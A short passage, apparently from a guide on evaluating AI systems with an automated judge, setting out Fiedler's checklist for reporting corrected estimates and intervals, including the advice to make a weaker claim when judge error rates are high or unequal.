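Fiedler's checklist for such reports also includes the name of the correction method and the sources of uncertainty that the interval covers. The shop's interval covers the limited number of answers and labels, but not the possibility that the judge makes different errors on live traffic than on the test replies. If the judge's error rates are high or differ between the systems being compared, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable number.
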